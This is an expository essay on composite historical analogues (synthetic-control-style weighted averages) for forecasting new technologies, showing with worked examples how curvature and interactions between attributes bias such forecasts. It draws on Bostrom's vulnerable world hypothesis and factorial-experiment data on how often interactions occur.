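# Do Technology Attributes Add Up? Interactions in Composite Historical Analogues

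## What a composite analogue is and what it assumes

A composite analogue is a forecast for a new case made from a weighted average of past cases. Forecasters can use one when a new technology has no close precedent. A single past technology, such as the railway or vaccines, resembles the new one in some respects but not others, while a mixture of several may match it on every property the forecaster chooses to measure. The new technology is the target. Each past technology that can receive weight is a donor, and together the donors form the donor pool. An attribute is a measured property, such as the price of one unit. The outcome is what the forecaster wants to predict, such as the number of years until most firms use the technology.

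The arithmetic is easy, but it assumes that the effects of different attributes can be added together. Critics doubt this for some pairs of attributes, such as the destructive power of nuclear weapons and the near-zero cost of copying software.

### Building a composite

The forecaster first chooses attributes that plausibly drive the outcome and scores the target and every donor on them. The forecaster then looks for non-negative donor weights that sum to one and make the donors' weighted average score on each attribute equal the target's score. The forecast is the weighted average of the donors' known outcomes, using the same weights.

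In an invented example, technologies are scored on two attributes, purchase cost and training required. Donor A scores 2 on both and took 12 years to reach wide use. Donor B scores 8 on cost and 2 on training, and took 30 years. Donor C scores 2 on cost and 8 on training, and took 24 years. The target scores 3.5 on both. Giving A half the weight and B and C a quarter each reproduces the target's scores on cost (0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 8 + 0.25 × 2 = 3.5) and training. The forecast time to wide use is then 0.5 × 12 + 0.25 × 30 + 0.25 × 24, or 19.5 years.

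Averages of this kind can match a target exactly only if it lies within the donors' convex hull, which is the set of all attribute profiles that such averages can produce. With two attributes, the hull is like the area inside a rubber band stretched around the donors' points on a graph. Here it is a triangle with corners A, B and C. A target that scored 8 on both attributes would lie outside the triangle, and the forecaster would have to settle for the nearest profile in it.

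### The origin in synthetic control

The procedure comes from synthetic control, a method economists use to estimate what would have happened to a region without some event. Abadie and Gardeazabal (2003) introduced it in *The Economic Costs of Conflict* to measure what terrorism had cost the Basque Country. Before the violence, the region was richer and more industrial than Spain as a whole, so a comparison with the Spanish average would have mixed the effect of terrorism with those earlier differences. They looked for the mixture of the 16 other Spanish regions that best resembled the Basque Country of the 1960s in income, investment, population density, industrial structure and schooling. The best match was about 85% Catalonia and 15% Madrid. The mixture's income per head in the 1960s was within $15 of the real region's $5,285, and in the 1980s and 1990s the real region's income was about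 10% lower than the mixture's. Several attributes did not match closely. The mixture had 196 people per square kilometre against 247 in the real region, and about 8% of its working-age population was illiterate against 3%. Industry made up 45% of Basque production but only 38% of the mixture's, because the Basque share was the highest in Spain and no average of other regions could reach it.

Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010), in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, worked out the theory and applied it to a tobacco control programme that California adopted in 1988. Their synthetic California was one third Utah, with smaller shares of Nevada, Montana, Colorado and Connecticut; the other 33 states in the donor pool received no weight. It closely matched California's actual cigarette sales over the 19 years before the programme. The same check showed a poor fit for New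 Hampshire, which had the highest sales per head in the pool in each of those years, so no mixture of other states could match it. Its average squared error was 3,437, against about 3 for California.

A technology forecast lacks this check. Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, argues that the method's credibility depends on how well the mixture tracks the affected region's outcome over a long period before the event. A new technology has no long record of outcomes, so the forecaster can confirm only that the attributes match. Even where such a record exists, it is an imperfect guide. Pickett, Hill and Cowan (2026), in *Synthetic Control Misconceptions*, ran simulations calibrated to Alaskan data and found no support for the common practice of choosing between versions of the method by how closely each fits the past.

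The missing record also matters because, when no mixture matches every attribute, someone has to decide which mismatches count most. Abadie and Gardeazabal chose the importance of each attribute so that the mixture would reproduce the path of Basque incomes in the 1960s. A technology forecaster has no such record and must rely on judgement or on patterns among the donors. Small choices can change how much importance an attribute gets. In a worked example by Pickett and colleagues, changing which category to leave out when coding a categorical variable moved the importance of a different variable from 25% to 46%. The textbook *Causal Inference: The Mixtape* adds that the weights are optimal only for a given list of attributes, which the analyst chooses.

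### The condition for success

Write xⱼ for the attribute scores of donor j, wⱼ for its weight, and m(x) for the expected outcome of a technology with scores x. Suppose the weights reproduce the target's scores x₀ exactly, so that x₀ = Σ wⱼxⱼ. Kellogg, Mogstad and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Matching and Synthetic Controls to Trade off Biases*, show that, noise aside, the forecast is then correct only if

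Σ wⱼ m(xⱼ) = m(Σ wⱼxⱼ).

The weighted average of the donors' expected outcomes must equal the expected outcome at the weighted average of their attributes. The forecaster can estimate the first quantity from historical data but wants to know the second. A perfect match on attributes does not by itself make them equal.

An outcome that is linear in the attributes meets the condition. Let m(x) = a + b·x, where a is a constant and b holds one slope for each attribute. The left side becomes Σ wⱼ(a + b·xⱼ) = a Σ wⱼ + b·Σ wⱼxⱼ. Because the weights sum to one, this equals a + b·x₀, the target's expected outcome. The proof doesn't use the rule against negative weights, which Abadie and Gardeazabal say is there to prevent extrapolation beyond the donors.

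In the invented case, a linear rule of two years, plus three years per point of cost and two per point of training, fits all three donors and also gives 19.5 years for the target. This agreement is weak evidence, because some linear rule will fit any three donors that form a triangle when plotted by cost and training, whatever the true relationship.

The usual justification for linearity is the linear factor model, which Abadie and colleagues write in essentially this form:

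Yᵢₜ = δₜ + θₜZᵢ + λₜUᵢ + εᵢₜ

Here Yᵢₜ is the outcome of region i in year t, δₜ is a change common to all regions, Zᵢ and Uᵢ are the region's measured and unmeasured attributes, and εᵢₜ represents temporary shocks. The coefficients θₜ and λₜ may vary by year, but within a year each attribute contributes its own term and the terms add.

Economists want a long record because some attributes are unmeasured. A mixture that follows a region's outcome for many years has probably matched Uᵢ as well, since otherwise the shocks would have had to cancel the mismatch year after year. Without a record, an error of λₜ(U₀ − Σ wⱼUⱼ) can remain in the forecast even if outcomes are perfectly linear in the attributes. Curth, Poon and colleagues (2023), in *Cautionary Tales on Synthetic Controls in Survival Analyses*, point out the same problem in medicine, where an outcome such as time to death is observed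 only once, so there are no earlier values to match.

Linearity is also easier to defend for regions than for technologies. Shi, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *On the Assumptions of Synthetic Control Methods*, trace it to the fact that a state consists of many people. *On the Misspecification of Linear Assumptions in Synthetic Control* (2023) gives the conditions, which are that a person's outcome depends on that person's characteristics and not on the state of residence, and that the mix of characteristics within each state stays constant over time. If there are finitely many types of resident, a state's smoking rate is the sum of each type's rate times its share of the population, which is linear in the shares. Averaging two states then amounts to pooling their residents. A machine of middling cost is not made up of cheap machines and expensive ones, so this argument gives no reason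 to expect its spread to be the average of theirs. Curth and colleagues likewise found that the argument did not apply to their survival data, where each unit is a single patient.

A linear approximation can still be useful. Abadie describes the factor model itself as an approximation to a more general, nonlinear process. *The Synthetic Control Method as a Tool*, a practitioners' guide from the Tax Policy Center, says the relationship should be approximately linear and the donors' attributes should resemble the target's. The second condition helps satisfy the first, because a gentle curve is nearly straight over a short distance.

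### Curvature in one attribute

The condition can fail even when there is only one attribute. Engelbrektson (2021), in *Why Synthetic Control estimators are biased and what to do about it*, gives an example in which the outcome is the square of the attribute. Two donors score 1 and 3, so their outcomes are 1 and 9. The target scores 2. Weighting the donors equally matches the target's score exactly but gives a forecast of 5, while the true outcome is 4.

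The size of the error depends on how far the donors lie from the target. Donors at 0 and 4 would match the target just as well and give a forecast of 8, while donors at 1.9 and 2.1 would give 4.01. For a square, the overshoot equals the weighted variance of the donors' scores. Exact matches are often not unique. Abadie notes that a target inside the convex hull will typically have infinitely many sets of weights that reproduce it, and *Graph-Regularized Synthetic Control for Stable Counterfactual Estimation under Donor Redundancy* (2026) describes a similar problem in large pools of similar donors. Every exact match has the same expected forecast if the outcome is linear in the matched attributes, but if the outcome is curved, the forecast depends on which match the software returns.

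An analyst with a record of past outcomes can sometimes detect this problem. In Engelbrektson's example, the weights that reproduce the target's outcome of 4 are 0.625 and 0.375, but they give an attribute score of 1.75 instead of 2. An analyst who tried to match both would find that no weights work. Noise can hide the mismatch. If shocks add 1 to the outcomes of the target and the lower donor and subtract 1 from the outcome of the higher donor, equal weights happen to match both the attribute and the outcome exactly. A technology forecaster with only the attribute to match would see a perfect fit with or without the noise.

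Someone who knew the shape of the curve could correct the composite by scoring the square of the attribute. The donors would then score 1 and 9 and the target 4, so the matching weights would be 0.625 and 0.375, which give the right forecast.

### Interaction between attributes

An interaction is the amount by which the effect of one attribute depends on the level of another. The simplest case has two attributes, each either low or high, and four outcomes:

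| | Attribute B low | Attribute B high |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute A low | 10 | 15 |
| Attribute A high | 20 | 60 |

Raising A adds 10 when B is low and 45 when B is high. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, 45 − 10 = 35, and starting from B instead gives the same number (40 − 5). The main effect of A is the average of its two effects, 27.5, which is a poor estimate of its effect at either level of B. Had the last cell been 25, raising A would have added 10 at either level of B. The interaction would then have been zero and the outcome additive, meaning that the joint effect of the two attributes was the sum of their separate effects.

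Additivity is a weaker condition than linearity. An outcome equal to the square of one attribute plus the square of another is additive, but a composite will forecast it incorrectly. Exact matches guarantee a correct forecast only if the attributes don't interact and the outcome is linear in each of them.

An interaction between attributes can make a composite's forecast wrong even when the outcome is linear in each attribute. Suppose the outcome is the product of two attributes, so that it rises in a straight line with either one when the other is held fixed. A target that scores 1 on both has an outcome of 1. Two donors, one scoring 2 and 0 and the other 0 and 2, match the target's attributes exactly when weighted equally, but both have an outcome of 0, so the forecast is 0. Re-scoring each attribute separately cannot fix this, because the product of two attributes cannot be written as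 a function of the first plus a function of the second.

More generally, if the outcome contains a term c·x₁x₂ and is otherwise linear, the forecast exceeds the truth by c times the weighted covariance of the two attributes among the donors. That covariance is negative when donors high on one attribute are low on the other, so the composite forecast is too low if c is positive.

### Extrapolation bias and interpolation bias

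Curth and colleagues, following Kellogg and colleagues, split the whole error, apart from noise, into two parts:

m(x₀) − Σ wⱼ m(xⱼ) = [m(x₀) − m(Σ wⱼxⱼ)] + [m(Σ wⱼxⱼ) − Σ wⱼ m(xⱼ)]

The first bracket is extrapolation bias, which arises because the composite's attributes do not match the target's. The second is interpolation bias, the error in the averaged outcomes that remains even when the attributes match exactly. Curvature and interaction can contribute to both.

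Both biases can occur together in the table above. Suppose the target is in the cell where both attributes are high, and donors occupy the other three. With low coded as 0 and high as 1, the target is at (1, 1), outside the convex hull of the donors. The closest profile a composite can reach is (0.5, 0.5), an equal mixture of the two donors that are high on one attribute each. The forecast is 17.5 and the truth is 60. If the outcome varies evenly between the corners, a technology at (0.5, 0.5) would have an outcome of 26.25, the average of the four cells. So of the 42.5-point shortfall, 33.75 is extrapolation bias and 8.75 is interpolation bias. If the target's outcome were 25 instead of 60, the outcome would be additive and interpolation bias would vanish, but the forecast would still be 7.5 too low because the composite doesn't reach the target's attributes.

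The obvious alternative is to use only the closest donor. This removes interpolation bias because nothing is averaged, but it leaves any extrapolation bias caused by the distance to that donor. In the example of the square, the true value is 4. The donor at 1 alone would give a forecast of 1 and the donor at 3 a forecast of 9, so the composite's forecast of 5 is closer than either. Kellogg and colleagues therefore treat the choice as a trade-off, and some estimators allow slightly more of one bias to reduce the other.

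## The objection that a combination can behave unlike its parts

The objection to composite analogues is that two attributes can together produce an outcome that neither produces alone. The usual example pairs the destructive ceiling of nuclear weapons (the greatest harm that one use can cause) with the copying cost of software (the cost of making one more working instance once the first exists). Nuclear weapons have a high ceiling and are very expensive to copy. Software costs almost nothing to copy, but one use of an ordinary program does little harm. For a technology with a high ceiling and a low copying cost, a forecaster who averaged the two histories would expect it to be fairly dangerous and fairly widely held, but people who raise the objection expect something much worse.

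### Easy nukes

The best-known version of the argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who was writing about the risks of invention, not forecasting methods. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and later work showed that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are difficult and expensive to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) imagines that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery in the right arrangement had been enough. The explosion would have been just as large, but almost anyone could have caused it.

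Szilard would want to keep this secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing he would have to tell them why, which would spread the secret. If the US government banned nuclear physics, the dismissed researchers would wonder why, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would discover it independently. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments might try to confiscate glass and batteries, but pieces of glass would remain scattered across the landscape for a long time. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, people flee the cities, the authorities execute anyone they catch with the materials, and informants and police raids reach into private homes. In the pessimistic one, societies break into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb.

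Nobody has used an atomic bomb in war since 1945, and according to Bostrom, only nine states possess one and no other group is believed ever to have had one. The history of glass, metal and batteries has been even less catastrophic. A forecaster who averaged the two histories would find nothing in either that resembled the world of easy nukes.

### The number of people able to act

Bostrom expects a different kind of world because so many people could act. He assumes that for any destructive act, however reckless, a small fraction of people would commit it, whether from ideological hatred, revenge, greed, delusion or curiosity. He calls those who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them the apocalyptic residual, and finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

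A trait this rare will probably be absent from a group of nine and present in a group of ten million. If each actor independently has a one-in-a-million chance of acting, the chance that at least one acts is about 0.001% with nine actors, 63% with a million and over 99.99% with ten million. The attackers don't have to coordinate. Bostrom accepts that one person with an easy nuke could hardly ruin civilisation, because building hundreds of bombs and taking them to hundreds of cities undetected would still be a huge undertaking. He fears that hundreds of people would each destroy one city.

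Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, puts a similar idea into a formula. Let E be the number of people or organisations able to end civilisation, and P the probability that any one of them does so in a given year. If they act independently and both numbers stay constant, the chance that civilisation survives for y years is

(1 − P)^(E × y)

and the median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P). For nuclear weapons Sotos sets E at about 2, for the leaders of the United States and Russia. With P at one in a million, the median is then about 350,000 years. For biotechnology he searched a database of medical research and found about 180,000 people who had each written at least five articles on genetic techniques in eight years. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) works out what would follow if each of 180,000 people had a one-in-a-million chance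 per year of creating a civilisation-ending plague. The median drops to 3.8 years. If the work also took so much money that only 2,755 entities could attempt it, the median would be 251 years.

These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows P and few people who write genetics papers could make and spread such a weapon. The structure of the calculation is more informative. E counts only people whose technology can end civilisation, so copying a technology raises E only if it is that destructive and the copy reaches someone new. A billion copies of a harmless program would add nothing. The effect of cheap copying therefore depends on the destructive ceiling, so the two attributes interact.

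Simply multiplying the attributes of two technologies can mislead, because the share of people willing to act probably falls as the harm rises. Bostrom thinks that malicious hackers have many of the same motives as people who would use a nuclear weapon, but that far more people would be willing to attack a computer. A forecaster who multiplied the number of hackers by the damage of a bomb would therefore overestimate the harm.

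The risk also does not rise in proportion to the number of willing people. Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk from technologies of this kind by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. His figures are about right if that number is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale covering three to six powers of ten, and today's residual is near the top of that range. Halving the residual lowers it by only about 0.3 of a power of ten, so in most cases enough attackers would remain.

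### Ease against destructiveness

Bostrom describes a trade-off between ease and destructiveness. The more harm a technology can do in one incident, the harder it can be to use and still threaten civilisation. One extreme is "very easy nukes", where anyone can make a portable thermonuclear weapon at the kitchen sink in an afternoon. He has no doubt that this would be enough to threaten civilisation.

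With "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to produce one bulky device with a yield of a few kilotons. Bostrom thinks this might fall short of the threshold. Most cities would probably survive, although a well-funded group such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, would become much more dangerous. With "moderately easy bio-doom", five semi-skilled people also need a year, but they produce a biological agent that can kill billions from a single release. Bostrom expects civilisation would then probably collapse within a few years.

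The trade-off does not by itself prove an interaction, because if danger were the sum of ease and destructiveness, more of one would also make up for less of the other. The two moderately easy cases differ only in their destructive ceiling, so comparing them shows the ceiling's effect at only one level of ease. A sum and a product differ at the extremes. If danger were a sum, a weapon with a high enough ceiling would pass the threshold even if no individual or small group could build it, whereas in a product the ceiling would add nothing until one of them could. Bostrom's definition is closer to a product because it requires a technology to be both very destructive and very easy to use. He puts nuclear war between states in a separate category, where the trouble comes from the incentives of a few powerful actors.

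### Weapons that copy themselves

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made a related argument nearly twenty years earlier, in a short talk in autumn 1999 that he expanded into the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (*Wired*, April 2000). In the published talk, *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads*, Joy (2000) observes that the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons of the twentieth century often required large-scale activity, such as uranium processing, or specialised knowledge and facilities that few people had. He expected the powerful technologies of the twenty-first century to be small, portable and usable by small groups, which would make them much harder to control.

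Joy explained the role of copying to Walker in *An Interview with Bill Joy*, also from 2000. People in a factory make a bomb and someone else sets it off, but a flu virus uses the body of each person it infects to make more of itself. Joy thought that genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms) could produce things that spread in the same way, so the harm could far exceed the scale of the original act. He also expected design work in these fields to move from laboratories to computers, until the barrier to entry disappeared.

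Easy copying increases the number of attackers in both Bostrom's scenario and Joy's. Each bomb in Bostrom's scenario still destroys one city, but in Joy's, copying also increases the harm from a single attack, because the weapon keeps copying itself after release. The destructive ceiling of a self-replicating weapon already includes the effect of replication, so a rule for building composites could count replication twice if it multiplied that ceiling by the ease of copying.

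Joy also worried less about villains than about an ordinary business venture that ends in a disaster nobody foresaw. If he was right, the people who could cause a disaster include everyone who uses the technology carelessly, and they far outnumber the apocalyptic residual.

### Why deterrence and non-proliferation need few holders

Nuclear weapons have done so little damage since 1945 partly because they are hard to make. Myhrvold (2013), in *Strategic Terrorism*, describes a general rule that, from bronze swords onward, deadlier weapons demanded larger investments and a bigger industrial base. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak and cost more than $26 billion in 2013 money. In manpower and capital it was comparable to the whole pre-war American car industry. According to Myhrvold, the expense was stabilising because very few actors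 could cause nuclear destruction, and each of their leaders was responsible for a large state that would suffer the reprisal. He believes the rule no longer holds, and points to nuclear proliferation, nerve agents and the falling cost of molecular biology.

Deterrence works by threatening retaliation, so the defender has to know whom to threaten. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) model a defender who faces several possible attackers, sees only an unreliable signal of which one attacked, and wants to punish only the guilty one. Kellogg Insight's article on this research, *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks*, gives the example of hackers who took sensitive data from American military networks in the early 2000s. The United States did not retaliate, according to the article, because attribution was difficult.

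Deterrence also requires that an attacker have something to lose. In testimony to Canadian legislators (available on openparliament.ca), the nuclear security expert Matthew Bunn said that a government can deter a state that sponsors terrorists, but that al Qaeda has no "return address" that it wants to defend in the same way. He still thought deterrence had some relevance to such groups. Bostrom argues that for the most destructive technologies, deterrence would be inadequate even if every attacker were certain to be caught, because some people would act anyway.

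Non-proliferation depends on a bottleneck in the supply of weapons and fissile material. Litwak, in *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism*, points out that if terrorists bought, stole or built a nuclear bomb, the weapon or its fissile material would still have come from a state. Controls on a few states therefore restrain everyone else too. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, thought a crude device would be alarmingly simple to build for someone who already had the plutonium. Nobody knows an easy way to make plutonium, and an international treaty controls its distribution, but there is no such bottleneck for glass and batteries.

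The nuclear record shows what happened when great destructive power was also scarce. If nuclear weapons receive half the weight in a composite, half of the forecast rests on a history in which scarcity made deterrence and treaties workable, even if the target technology is cheap to copy.

Control of nuclear weapons was at times spread among more people than a count of nuclear states suggests. Bostrom cites the former defence analyst Daniel Ellsberg, who claimed that for a significant part of the Cold War, officers several levels down the chain of command had the authority to launch American weapons. But all of these officers served an identifiable state that an enemy could threaten.

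### The objection on a unit square

To see how this affects the arithmetic, suppose each technology has two scores from 0 to 1, one for its destructive ceiling and one for how cheaply it can be copied. The outcome is the harm that individuals and small groups do with the technology on their own initiative, and we assume this harm equals the product of the two scores.

| | Destructive ceiling | Cheapness of copying | Outcome |
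|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Software | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hand tool | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Target | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The zeros are a simplification, since people commit crimes with software and hand tools. The outcome definition also excludes war between states, in which nuclear weapons have killed a great many people.

As in the earlier two-by-two table, the target lies outside the donors' convex hull, and the closest composite is an equal mixture at (0.5, 0.5). Here the mixture is half nuclear weapons and half software. The forecast is 0 and the true value is 1. Extrapolation bias accounts for 0.75 of the error and interpolation bias for 0.25.

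Negative weights remove the mismatch without improving the forecast. Suppose nuclear weapons and software each have a weight of 1 and the hand tool has a weight of −1. The weights sum to one, and the composite scores 1 on both attributes, exactly matching the target. The forecast is 0 + 0 − 0, which is still 0. Since the attributes now match, the entire error is interpolation bias by definition, even though the target lies outside the hull.

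No other weights would help, because every donor has an outcome of 0 and so does any weighted sum of them. We also couldn't tell from the donors that anything is missing, because an outcome of 0 for every possible technology would fit all three perfectly. So would any multiple of the product of the two scores, whatever its size or sign.

The forecast also fails for a second target inside the hull, at (0.5, 0.5), where the true outcome is 0.25. Equal weights on nuclear weapons and software match the target's attributes exactly but give a forecast of 0, which is 0.25 too low. If the pool also contains a donor at (1, 1) with an outcome of 1, equal weights on that donor and the hand tool match the attributes just as well but give a forecast of 0.5, which is 0.25 too high.

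These errors equal the covariance of the two attributes among the weighted donors, which is −0.25 in the first mixture and +0.25 in the second. If Myhrvold is right that deadlier weapons used to cost more, a pool of historical weapons will tend to resemble the first mixture, and forecasts based on it will be too low wherever destructive power and cheap copying reinforce each other.

### Doubts about the thought experiment

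The easy nukes scenario is a sensible way to look for an interaction, because it keeps the explosion the same and changes how hard it is to produce. But Bostrom inferred the important outcome, the one for a technology that is both destructive and easy to make, rather than observing it. His argument establishes that two attributes can interact strongly, provided that some people would use such a weapon and nobody could stop them in time. It does not show how often attributes interact. A forecaster who scores technologies on ten attributes has 45 pairs to consider, and Bostrom's scenario covers one of them, which he chose because it was so extreme.

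The scenario also changes more than copying cost, since it makes the first bomb easy to build and removes the need for rare materials. If a weapon instead took billions of dollars to develop and a few cents to copy, few people could use it while the developer kept every copy secure. Cheap copying would have the effect that Bostrom describes only after a copy, or the instructions for making one, left the developer's control.

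The economist Robin Hanson responded to Bostrom in a 2018 blog post titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Bostrom's hypothesis is that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger than they are now. Hanson acknowledges that Bostrom leaves open whether this is true. Hanson doubted what many people in the technology world were claiming at the time, that small groups were becoming able to do ever more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes. He had yet to see a data series showing this trend for any of them.

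Hanson later added a comment from the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of the lethality of weapons through history. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, however, nuclear weapons were about as lethal as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. People still make the claim that Hanson questioned. AEI's *The Adaptability Dividend* (2025), for example, asserts that technology is improving the destructive capacity of individuals faster than the defences of states.

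Hanson's point is a good answer to anyone who thinks the trend is already visible, but a weaker answer to the objection about composites. If harm by small groups depends on the product of destructive power and cheapness, and the most destructive weapons have all been expensive, then the harm would show little trend until somebody invented a cheap one. Sandberg's finding that lethality per dollar stayed roughly constant fits this account, because it means that lethality and cost rose together. But the finding fits equally well if the two attributes never interact, so the missing trend can't settle whether they do.

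Hanson also worried that "bad cases make bad law". People can find extreme and unlikely scenarios that favour more governance and others that favour less, and he thought it might be very hard to weigh them against each other. Forecasters face a similar risk if they abandon composites for every new technology because composites would fail for one imaginable combination.

Nielsen takes Bostrom's hypothesis more seriously, though he does not claim that it is true. He asks whether there are "recipes for ruin", meaning simple, cheap and nearly ungovernable ways to cause immense destruction. He calls the rough opposite of Bostrom's hypothesis the Friendly World Hypothesis. Under it, technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even without stronger governance.

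Some of his examples suggest that past pairings of attributes are poor evidence about what is possible. Nuclear weapons are expensive, even though the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices. They are expensive because that energy is difficult to release, and nobody could have known in advance how difficult it would be.

Nielsen also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and a surface covered in magnesium sand, each grain protected by a thin layer of oxide. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would probably never have seen one. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide, and an intense spark with a little added oxygen might start a fire that spread across the planet. The danger would seem absurd until the inhabitants understood the chemistry, and then the fire would be easy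 to start. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the science, so the planet is another example of what might be possible.

Nielsen considers the reply that if an easy route to disaster existed, people or nature would already have stumbled on it. This would be persuasive if they had searched most of the possibilities. But there are so many ways to arrange molecules, for instance, that billions of years of chance events have covered only a minute fraction of them. People who understand the underlying science do not search at random, and Nielsen notes that new weapons usually come from improved understanding. The absence of a cheap and devastating weapon from the donor pool is therefore only limited evidence that nobody can build one.

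Nielsen concedes that the hypothesis can't be tested in the usual sense, because it covers all possible future technologies. Inventing a cheap technology that wiped everyone out would refute the friendly view, but it would not show that the disaster had been nearly inevitable. He thinks that people can still judge how plausible the hypothesis is from what they know of fire, pandemics and nuclear weapons, and that their judgements depend a good deal on their professional background.

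His most awkward point for composites is that a technology's destructive power depends on its surroundings. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials, firefighters and building laws than in one without them, so a single score for its destructive ceiling would be wrong for at least one of them. The same applies to the target. If good defences arrived before a cheap and powerful weapon did, the harm could be far smaller than the product of the weapon's two scores suggests.

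## The reply that interactions are rare

One reply to the objection is that strong interactions are unusual, so a forecaster who ignores them will usually lose little accuracy. Much of the evidence comes from the design of experiments, a branch of statistics that engineers use to study machines and industrial processes. An experimenter changes several settings (the factors) and measures an outcome (the response). Statisticians in this field have long expected a few factors, each acting on its own, to account for most of the variation in the response. If attributes affect technologies the way factors affect machines, composites are fairly safe to use.

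### Sparsity, hierarchy and heredity

This expectation has three parts. Effect sparsity means only a few effects are large. Effect hierarchy means main effects tend to be larger than interactions between two factors, which tend to be larger than interactions among three or more. Effect heredity means an interaction is more likely to be large if its factors have large main effects. Some analysts apply a strong version of heredity and accept an interaction only when both factors have main effects, while others require only one.

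*STAR* (2017), a paper on controlling false discoveries, traces the idea of heredity to Yates's 1937 work on factorial experiments, and the term to Hamada and Wu in 1992. *Automated Analysis of Experiments using Hierarchical Garrote* (2024) treats the principles as knowledge that experimenters have gained over time, and still relies on them to interpret experiments too small to separate every effect.

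Suppose factors A, B and C each have a low and a high setting, and an engineer runs only four of the eight combinations. If C is high in exactly those runs where A and B are at the same level, the main effect of C and the interaction between A and B produce identical patterns in the results, so no calculation can separate them. The analyst will usually credit the main effect, because hierarchy makes it the more likely cause. That interpretation assumes interactions are small, so the experiment can't be evidence that they are.

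### A test on 113 responses

Better evidence comes from full factorial experiments, in which the experimenter runs every combination of settings and can estimate every interaction. In a doctoral thesis at MIT, *System Regularities in Design of Experiments and Their Application*, Li (2006) collected 46 of them from journals and textbooks. Li also published the work with Sudarsanam and Frey that year. The experiments came from biology, chemistry, materials, mechanical engineering, manufacturing and other fields. Each factor had two levels. All but four of the experiments had three or four factors, and the largest had seven. Many measured more than one outcome, so the collection contains 113 responses.

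Li then used a method devised by the statistician Lenth, which doesn't require repeated runs, to decide which effects were large enough to count. The method multiplies the median size of all the effects on a response, both main effects and interactions, by 1.5. It then sets aside any effect larger than 2.5 times that result and multiplies the median size of the rest by 1.5 to estimate how much effects vary through chance alone. Multiplying this estimate by a value from the t-distribution gives a margin of error with roughly 95% confidence. Li classed an effect as active if it fell outside that margin.

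| Type of effect | Possible effects | Active effects | Share active | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect | 410 | 170 | 41% | 37% to 46% |
| Two-factor interaction | 569 | 63 | 11% | 9% to 14% |
| Three-factor interaction | 383 | 26 | 6.8% | 4.5% to 9.8% |
| Four-factor interaction | 141 | 4 | 2.8% | 0.8% to 7.1% |

(The text below this table in the thesis gives 7.4% for two-factor interactions and, a few sentences later, 2.2% for three-factor ones, but the counts yield 11% and 6.8%, and Li uses these higher figures in the chapter's conclusions.)

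The shares support the reply. A main effect was almost four times as likely to be active as a two-factor interaction, and the median main effect was about four times as large as the median interaction. Experimenters usually report an interaction as half the difference between a factor's effects at the two levels of another factor. With a ratio of four to one, the factor's effect is therefore 25% above its average at one level and 25% below it at the other. A forecaster could often accept an error of that size.

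But there are many more possible interactions than main effects, so even if only a small share of them are active, that is still a large number. Of the 263 active effects in the table, 93 (35%) were interactions. Li also found many interactions larger than the median main effect, and advised caution in applying hierarchy.

Lenth's method also assumes that few effects are real, because it compares each effect with the median effect on the same response. If all seven effects in a three-factor experiment were real and equally large, the margin of error would exceed them all and the method would class none as active. Almost half of Li's responses came from three-factor experiments. The 11% is therefore the share of two-factor interactions that stood out from the other effects, and the share that were real could be higher.

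### When both factors matter

The finding on heredity fits the reply less well. When both factors in a pair had active main effects, their interaction was active in 33% of cases, compared with 4.5% when only one did and 0.48% when neither did. Three-factor interactions followed the same pattern, falling from 15% when all three main effects were active to 1.2% when none was.

A sensible forecaster scores attributes, such as destructive ceiling and copying cost, because each seems likely to affect the harm a technology does. If those judgements are right, nearly every pair on the list belongs to the group with a 33% rate. Assuming pairs are independent, the chance that at least one interaction is active is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%, for three attributes (three pairs), and 1 − 0.67¹⁰, or about 98%, for five attributes (ten pairs).

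| Attributes | Pairs | Chance of an active pair at 11% each | Chance of an active pair at 33% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 30% | 70% |
| 5 | 10 | 69% | 98% |

If some of the chosen attributes don't matter, the true chance will be lower than the last column shows. But even at the overall rate of 11%, a set of five attributes is more likely than not to contain an active pair. Li reached a similar conclusion for machines, calculating that a system with four factors probably has at least one active interaction, and that a system with twelve probably has about 22, two thirds of them involving three factors.

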